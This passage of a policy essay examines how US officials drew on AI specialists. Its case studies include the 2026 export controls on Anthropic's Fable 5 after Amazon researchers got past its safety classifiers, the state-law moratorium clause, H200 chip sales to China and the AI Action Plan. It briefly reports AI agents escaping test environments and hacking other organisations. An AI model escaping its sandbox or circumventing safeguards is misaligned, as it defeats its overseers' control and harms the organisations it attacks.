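independent advisers. Suppose *r* is 0.5. The aide who phones three specialists then gets the equivalent of one and a half independent opinions. If she phoned all of the estimated 200 in Washington, she would get about two. If *r* were 0.1, the 200 would be worth nearly ten. Nobody has measured *r* for AI specialists. It would take dated forecasts from many of them, scored later and compared by funder and training. Specialists who agree because they have read the same sound test results would not necessarily have a high *r*.

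They disagree about remedies. In 2023 Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed licences, while Matheny, who joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust that year, recommended them. OpenAI and Anthropic also split over the Senate talks in September 2026. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler 1992) found something similar among American nuclear arms control experts, who were several factions with common ground against shared rivals. If AI specialists are similar, they will often criticise one another's proposed laws but less often question the beliefs they all hold, such as those about how quickly models will improve.

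Haas says that experts, unlike interest groups, would withdraw from a debate if the evidence undermined their beliefs about causes, but also that their ties to one another strengthen their commitments and discourage them from recanting. In a field where a few funders pay for many of the jobs, recanting could also end someone's career.

Mistakes are easier to catch when drafts are public. In April 2023 Alstott said he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers, and he asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the proposal was not final. Keeping a draft private is normal, but it meant dozens of staffers could absorb the idea before its critics had seen it. By contrast, anyone could read Lieu's shutdown bill and notice that it might not cover the Hugging Face attack.

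### How the early warnings turned out

The specialists have turned out to be closer to the truth on two points than Venkatasubramanian, who in 2023 called the focus on cataclysmic risk "speculative science fiction". Mythos could find thousands of serious software flaws, and AI agents at three companies left their test environments and hacked other organisations. These events also weaken Omaar's comparison with the collider, because AI systems have now had small versions of the accident that people feared, whereas no collider made even a small black hole.

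The other warnings are harder to score. Alstott told senators in 2023 that AI might help people make biological weapons, but the events that alarmed Congress in 2026 concerned computers. An agent that breaks into a website doesn't show that AI will kill everyone. Venkatasubramanian's questions about how likely such claims are to be true, and how anyone knows, still have no agreed answer. His side was also right about present harms, since deepfakes and chatbots hurt people in the meantime. No complete list exists of what the specialists predicted in 2023, so it is easy to remember the warnings that came true and forget the rest.

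This record is a good reason for policymakers to listen to specialists about what the next models may be able to do. It offers much less guidance on which laws to write, because Congress never tried the licences that many specialists favoured. It also complicates the case for a wider range of advisers. If Congress had given every AI expert equal weight in 2023, it might have heard less about the risks that became urgent three years later.

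### What each remedy would fix

The aide with a week to write a bill could get bad advice because she lacks time, because her advisers have interests of their own, because they share the same mistakes, or because the facts she needs are inside a company. The main proposals address different parts of this:

| Remedy | Lack of time | Advisers' interests | Shared mistakes | Hidden facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
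| A new Office of Technology Assessment | A little | Yes | Partly | Yes, if its board used its subpoena power |
| Larger committee staffs | Yes | Mostly | Only if committees hire widely | Yes, if committees used their subpoenas |
| Privately paid fellows | Yes | No | Only if funders differ | No |
| Outside auditors | No | Only if the company doesn't choose them | A little | Yes |

A revived Office of Technology Assessment would do the most to reduce shared mistakes, because it would have a bipartisan board and outside reviewers. It could be the "broker" that Kevin Kosar wants Congress to have, to help legislators see "what they're not being told". But it would cost about $100 million a year, and its full studies would come too late for the aide. Kosar calls the existing technology team at the Government Accountability Office "better than nothing".

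Larger committee staffs would let policymakers get advice more quickly, from people Congress employs. Twenty new AI specialists at $250,000 each, including benefits, would cost $5 million a year. They would probably come from the same fellowships and companies as current advisers, though, so committees would have to recruit some of them from elsewhere, such as universities or cybersecurity firms. Canada has a cheaper arrangement, but it relies on an even smaller circle of about a dozen experts who regularly advise policymakers.

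Fellows are the quickest way to add staff, and many stay in public life. Founders Pledge, which supports Horizon, says in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that everyone who finished Horizon's fellowship remained in policy or public service. Stretton's rule against fellows working on their funders' issues would remove the conflict of interest, but it would also stop a foundation that cares about AI from paying for AI expertise. Aides might then rely more on company briefings. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, suggested fully disclosing who backs each fellow. That seems better, especially if several funders with different views each paid for some of the fellows.

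Auditors could supply facts that fellows and committee aides cannot find on their own, but they would not tell Congress how to respond. Under the September accord, the companies hire the auditors, which gives auditors who want to be hired again a reason to be lenient. A law could have the government choose the auditors, charge the companies for the work and send the findings to the committees. Even then, the auditors might come from the same small field, which includes METR and Redwood, the organizations that reviewed the Hugging Face attack.

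## Four federal decisions and the part specialists played in them

Particular decisions are the best place to see whether a shortage of specialists harms policy. It is tempting to judge them by how they turned out, but that mixes skill with luck. An official who closes a bridge on an engineer's warning may have decided well even if the bridge would have stood for another century. Five questions avoid most of this problem:

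1. Had officials said beforehand what would make them act, and what would make them stop?
2. Did they consult the people in government who knew most about the subject, while the answer could still change something?
3. Did they take about as long as the danger allowed?
4. Had Congress given them the power for this sort of purpose?
5. Did they undo the decision soon afterwards and, if so, had they learned anything new?

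The last question comes closest to judging by results. A quick reversal can be a good sign, since it's better to correct a mistake within two weeks than to defend it for years. None of the five questions explains why officials decided badly. A lack of expertise was the cause only if the same officials, with the same allies and enemies, would have decided differently had they been better informed.

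### Eighteen days of export controls on Fable

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Its post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity and released Claude Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department restricted both versions, and Anthropic switched them off worldwide.

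The government had spent the spring arguing over who should test such models. The Office of the National Cyber Director wanted a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, and Commerce officials resisted. One person called the dispute a "knife fight", according to a Washington Post article that thezvi quotes in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*. In early May CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its new director, Chris Fall, said the agreements would help CAISI "scale" its work, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Commerce then removed the announcement from its website, which a Post reporter attributed to sensitivities in the cyber director's office. In the deleted text, CAISI claimed to have completed more than 40 evaluations,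 including some of unreleased models.

Trump's executive order of 2 June settled much of this argument by giving the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. It also gave officials 60 days to work out which models deserved extra scrutiny. They restricted Fable ten days into that period.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on frontier models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
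| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive warns the White House that users can get around Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June | Commerce imposes export controls, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way past Fable's safeguards that led the model to identify software flaws. A person familiar with the matter told Politico that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap*).

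On the Friday morning, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to discuss the warning. They wanted Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, took part in three calls with them and other officials that day. He argued that the bypass was specific, and much less serious than a general "jailbreak" that would unlock everything the safeguards were meant to block. Bessent and Cairncross were not persuaded. A White House official said they had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof".

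Anthropic had about 90 minutes' notice, according to Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, and Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

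Officials probably expected a complete shutdown. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that they wanted to block Fable for everybody and chose export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model down. Ball likewise thought they chose the one tool they were fairly sure would take it off the market.

On 12 June Anthropic wrote that the bypass technique had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, but that every other model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, though CyberScoop reported that some outside cybersecurity and AI experts also sharply disagreed with the White House. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, compared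 the order to imposing the death penalty for a speeding ticket.

### Where the government's testers were

The government's own AI experts seem to have been more involved than the first accounts suggested. Cai and Haslett name eight senior officials who met or joined the calls, none of whom worked at CAISI. But CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before the shutdown, according to Transformer, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on what it could do. On the Monday after the order, Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

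These accounts are compatible if CAISI worked on the model before and after the order but had little part in the decision. Transformer calls CAISI's role peripheral and describes the outcome as a "war of influence" among people close to the president, including Bessent, Wiles, the former AI czar David Sacks and several business leaders.

Officials did consult experts at the NSA, which is very good at judging attacks on computers. The NSA presumably confirmed that the bypass worked, but finding out whether it made anyone more dangerous required giving the same tasks to rival models and comparing the results. CAISI routinely makes such comparisons and could probably have done a rough one in a day or two. Officials seem to have heard the argument mainly from Amodei, whom they had little reason to trust.

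On the day Anthropic released Fable, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out Trump's order (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Because of the pause, the public learned what CAISI thought of Fable's safeguards only from Anthropic, which had built them. There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, though, since a detailed report on a model's hacking ability could help people who want to use it for hacking.

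Republican Senator Ted Budd objected for a different reason. In a June letter his office published, he pointed out that CAISI had publicly compared Chinese models with American ones, most recently on 1 May. It had also exposed security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which helped American businesses avoid them. He supported the NSA's new role and asked that CAISI be allowed to work alongside the agency and publish where possible.

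Ball went further, telling The Cognitive Revolution that the government could end up testing models the public doesn't know exist against standards it can't disclose. He sees society as a system for processing information, in which many people work on a problem at once and catch one another's mistakes. By his rough count, 20 people in the administration were improvising a system for governing AI, and 15 of them had little context for the subject. He didn't blame them, since senior officials have many other things to do.

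House members have proposed several ways to strengthen CAISI. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its present role into law and require a study of moving it out of NIST. Part of the draft Great American AI Act would have let CAISI license the private auditors who check frontier developers, though the developers could have ignored the auditors' advice. Transformer reports that some members have considered moving CAISI to another department, because Commerce exists to promote growth. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

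A statute would make it harder for a hostile White House to close the office, but it wouldn't make the president's advisers ask for its opinion. Britain's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but it appears to have more influence partly because of who works there. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

### The administration's case

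White House officials had complaints beyond Amazon's finding. Two of them spoke anonymously to the Washington Post, whose article also ran in The Spokesman-Review as *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*. They said that several weeks before the order, Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organisations that would receive advanced access to Mythos, and officials had approved it. By their account, the company later disclosed that about 50 more already had access, and took days to name them. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China.

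While others urged caution, officials at the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA then pushed for export controls. They saw Amazon's warning as the latest in a series of lapses. They also thought Anthropic was treating an emergency too casually, because technical experts they had asked for on Friday morning didn't reach Washington until Sunday night. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) quotes a senior official blaming the company's "recklessness".

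Anthropic disputes much of this. A person close to the company said that it had not withheld the partner's name, that it had quickly revoked the Korean firm's access, and that the administration first threatened export controls on the Friday. A spokesman said the company's senior technical staff had met officials online all weekend.

The administration's case is strongest on the 50 extra recipients. Officials who agreed to 111 recipients had good reason to be angry when they learned of 160 or so, particularly if they were relying on the list to keep a hacking tool out of Chinese hands. Their complaint that Anthropic had not complied with the voluntary testing regime is much weaker, because the order's process didn't exist yet. Anthropic also says it worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release.

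Ball was suspicious because the official explanation kept changing. By his account, officials first complained that they couldn't reach Amodei, then stressed the bypass, and mentioned the Korean company, SK Telecom, only some days later. He thought they had panicked and invented justifications afterwards. He also thought SK Telecom was an obvious candidate for help with its defences, since its corporate group includes a leading maker of the memory that AI chips need.

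The legal basis for the letter counts somewhat against Ball's view. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, explain that Commerce relied partly on a rule about goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. A worry about who had received Mythos fits that rule at least as well as a worry about Fable's safeguards. So officials may have had the worry about Mythos on 12 June without mentioning it in public, or they may simply have needed a rule to cite.

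### Judging the order

The order is weakest on stated criteria. Officials had not said how serious a bypass must be before the government would act, and the letter gave Anthropic no specific problem to fix. Anthropic thinks the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

Its speed is easier to defend. The letter came little more than a day after Amazon's warning, but waiting a month for a full evaluation would have been foolish if foreign hackers could have used the same trick. Officials had also tried to get a voluntary withdrawal first. According to Transformer, one of them told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. On that view, officials had not backed down when they lifted the controls after 18 days, because they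 had always meant them to be temporary.

Lawyers disagree about whether the directive fits export control law. Mayer Brown's lawyers call the use of export controls novel in two ways. Commerce had not previously treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its code or its weights (the numbers set by training), as a controlled technology. Commerce had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if no underlying technology or code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over some kinds of remote access, which suggests that some members thought the department lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

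Alan Rozenshtein, a legal scholar, was more favourable to the government's position, calling it "facially plausible". He said export controls could create a licensing system in practice, according to Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*. That would be odd, because Trump had declared ten days earlier that his order did not authorise mandatory licensing.

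The reversal came after Anthropic trained another classifier, which by the company's own figures blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable, as Hadas Gold reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*. That review would have been more useful before the shutdown. Politics mattered too, since Bessent and Wiles had pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic to restore access.

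There were probably several causes. The administration had been fighting with Anthropic for months. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, and in March a federal judge, Rita Lin, wrote that the statute did not allow the government to brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. In April the White House removed CAISI's previous director, a former Anthropic employee, after four days in the job.

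But a feud can't explain everything, because in June 2026 the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners known to the government. OpenAI complied but said the process shouldn't become the long-term default. Officials were evidently worried about hacking by more than one company's model, although they gave Anthropic an order rather than a request. Commercial rivalry is also a poor explanation, since Amazon had invested in Anthropic.

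Ball listed three factors, which were real security concerns, politics and a lack of context, and admitted that he didn't know how much each mattered. His criticism is a little more credible because it went against his own interests, as he was about to join OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor.

The officials' lack of expertise probably affected how they acted more than their decision to act. Better-informed officials would probably still have done something, given how little they trusted the company after what happened with the list. But if someone they trusted had told them that weaker models on sale that day could do the same things, they might have asked for a fix within a week and kept the worldwide shutdown in reserve.

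### A clause in the budget bill

In May 2025, House Republicans put a clause into Trump's main tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their laws on AI for ten years. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. On 3 June, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, wrote on X that she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had. Her no vote could have defeated the bill, though House leaders would probably have cut the clause or found another vote.

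This clearly shows inattention, though more to the bill than to AI. The bill ran to more than a thousand pages, and Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, told constituents at a town hall that he hadn't known about another of its provisions, on judges' power to enforce contempt orders. To find the AI clause, which took up about two pages, Greene needed an aide with time to read the bill, not an understanding of language models. The clause was already known, since 40 state attorneys general had written to Congress against it on 16 May.

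Committee members had less excuse, because they had discussed the clause. A House subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation on 21 May, with witnesses for and against state laws. The hearing could hardly have improved the text, because the full committee had approved the clause a week earlier and the floor vote was a day away.

The clause was also a poor fit for a budget bill. A bill of this kind can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but senators can strike out provisions whose effect on federal money is merely incidental. Senator Ted Cruz therefore tied the ban to broadband funding, so that states that wanted a share would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. This connected the clause to the budget, but its main purpose was still to determine who could regulate AI.

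Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz that exempted some laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. She abandoned it a day later because she didn't think the exemptions would hold. In the early hours of 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it.

Senators disliked the idea less than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted for removal after his compromise had collapsed. Supporters tried again that autumn in the annual defence bill, and negotiators were still divided in September 2026 over how far federal rules should override state ones.

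The clause existed because of ideology and lobbying. Many Republicans believed that fifty sets of state rules would slow the country in a race with China, and technology companies wanted a single national standard. A supporter who knew a great deal about AI could have voted for the clause for those reasons. Specialists in frontier risks opposed it, but they don't seem to have decided its fate. The politicians who fought it hardest talked mostly about children, musicians and states' rights.

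Specialists could have helped choose which state laws the clause would block. By June 2026, Ball, who supports a federal law, thought its advocates were targeting the wrong ones. California, New York and Illinois had passed rules for frontier developers with very similar language on transparency, so companies faced little of the confusion that advocates complained about. He saw more trouble in the hundreds of state laws on deepfakes and in an Illinois law that reserves mental health services for humans, which a chatbot might break by comforting someone who is sad. A sweeping ban would have removed the useful rules along with the confusing ones, whereas a drafter who knew both kinds of law could have written a clause that removed only the confusing ones.

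### Selling H200 chips to China

If Washington makes poor decisions about AI because too few people follow it, it should do better on subjects that many people follow. Sales of advanced chips to China are the obvious test, because by December 2025 specialists had argued about them for more than three years. Several think tanks worked on the issue, and some officials who had designed the original export controls had moved to research jobs in the city and kept publishing on them. Opponents of sales thought the chips would help Chinese developers and the Chinese military catch up. Supporters thought sales would make China more dependent on American hardware and reduce the earnings of Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival.

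That month the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was much more powerful than the chips Nvidia had been allowed to offer there, though Trump kept the company's newest chips out of the deal. According to Lau and colleagues, the decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had become close to Trump.

On paper, this decision passes several of the tests. Commerce had clear legal authority over chip exports, unlike over chatbots, though Trump's demand for a 25% share of the sales was unusual. Nobody rushed, and officials had plenty of analysis. The decision also included a criterion, since only approved customers could buy the chips.

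The problem was how Commerce applied it. In November 2026 a New York Times investigation found that the department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble servers from them. Some of them had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of the Chinese military. On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records that showed approvals for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips as of 11 May. Tencent had approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000, together about a quarter of the total. Both are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

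None of those chips had shipped by May, so the approvals had by then added nothing to China's computing power. The Chinese government's reluctance may be part of the reason. Ball thought it liked to show the world it could manage without American chips, even as Chinese developers begged for access to them. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

The policy collapsed for reasons that had little to do with the specialists' arguments. In late October the Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company and major Nvidia customer, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Megaspeed already faced allegations that it had helped restricted chips reach China. Huang acknowledged an affair with her, resigned on 12 November, and got his job back 11 days later after Trump lobbied Nvidia's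 board. Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling before they heard from Nvidia's lawyers, and the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

On 16 November, during the scandal, Commerce issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. A week later it put Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. Members of Congress tried to add chip controls to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China.

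This case is evidence against the idea that more specialists alone would produce better decisions. The agents who investigated Megaspeed knew what to look for, and anyone in the administration who wanted the argument against H200 sales could have found it in an afternoon. Huang's access to the president mattered more than the available expertise.

Without the specialists, Trump might have approved the newest chips too, but no one can check this. There is better evidence that the specialists' years of work helped in November 2026. When the scandal made Congress want to act, members could revise at least four existing chip bills instead of starting from nothing, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict. On frontier models, Congress had fewer settled bill texts and no bipartisan scandal to unite it.

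The original decision also may not have been a mistake. Someone who wanted China to rely on American chips could have made it in good faith and with full information. The approvals for companies linked to military suppliers are harder to excuse, because the administration's own policy was to choose which customers could buy the chips.

### An Action Plan with one main author

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, came about in nearly the opposite way. The White House's small science office led the work, and Ball wrote most of the document. An executive order in Trump's first week had called for the plan. Ball told Statecraft that the draft was about three-quarters finished by late April. He then spent two and a half months persuading agencies to support it.

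Departments usually comment on an entire document like this, and they can argue for months. Ball sent each agency only the parts that concerned it, so he was running between 20 and 40 small negotiations at once. The rest of the White House saw the full text about a month before publication, and most agencies saw it at the last minute. Ball also used AI models to predict agencies' objections, so he had answers ready for officials who had been at their agencies for 30 years.

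This kept the plan quick and readable, and made leaks less likely. It also meant that few people outside the White House saw the whole plan early enough to notice what was missing. The public sent a little over 10,000 comments. Ball found some of them extremely useful, especially on power for data centers. Others came from groups he would never have thought to ask, such as dairy farmers, but he didn't have time to write a section on agriculture.

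The plan was written quickly, but Ball had done most of the research behind it before he joined the government, and he concluded that the White House was a poor place to develop new ideas. So the plan depended on a specialist arriving with his proposals already worked out. This is good evidence that one knowledgeable person in the right job can matter a great deal. It's also a risky way to run a government, because the next adviser's ready-made proposals might be bad.

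The plan did well on stated criteria. Ball organised more than 90 recommendations under a few dozen objectives and tried to give agencies steps they could take with the legal powers and money they already had. That also avoided most legal problems. The recommendations were not binding, so carrying them out depended on the agencies' cooperation.

Eleven months later, Ball estimated that the government had done 30% to 40% of the plan. He counted progress on connecting large electricity users to the grid and on the military's use of AI. Some of the work was classified, he said, so outsiders couldn't see it. His figure is an informed guess about his own plan, made about ten months after he left government. A proper count would require going through the recommendations one by one and asking each agency for evidence. Even so, completing a third of a long list in under a year is respectable, particularly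 when the list includes projects as hard as high-security data centers.

Ball's own criticisms were mostly about omissions. He thought the plan read more like three dozen themes than a single strategy, and he had wanted detailed studies of how hospitals and the Department of Veterans Affairs could use AI. More seriously, the plan offered almost nothing on how to respond when a model frightened people, the gap that mattered most in June 2026. He left that out more for political reasons than out of ignorance, partly because the administration wasn't ready to hear it and partly because he thought Congress should make such rules.

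By then some senior officials had also gone against what the plan did cover. One of its main aims was to sell American AI abroad, and in the same month Trump signed an order creating a programme to offer allies complete packages of chips, models and other tools, with faster reviews of export licences. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) pointed out how badly the action against Anthropic fitted that aim. Ball had spent part of the previous year assuring foreigners, especially Europeans, that the United States would not switch off their models in a fit of anger.

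He thought career civil servants and junior political staff had read the plan and were carrying it out well, but that cabinet secretaries react to events and don't necessarily read every strategy the administration publishes. He noticed that by June 2026 the secretaries were reinventing several of the plan's ideas, including a bigger role for CAISI and testing by independent outsiders.

A larger science office might have reminded the agencies of the plan's recommendations. Ball admitted that he was better at writing than at getting an intelligence agency to do something, and said the office would need more people who knew how the agencies worked. He also thought that agencies tend to carry out the parts of an order that have deadlines or that the president is about to give a speech on. Most of the plan's recommendations had neither. He said the White House chief of staff can rarely look more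 than about ten days ahead.
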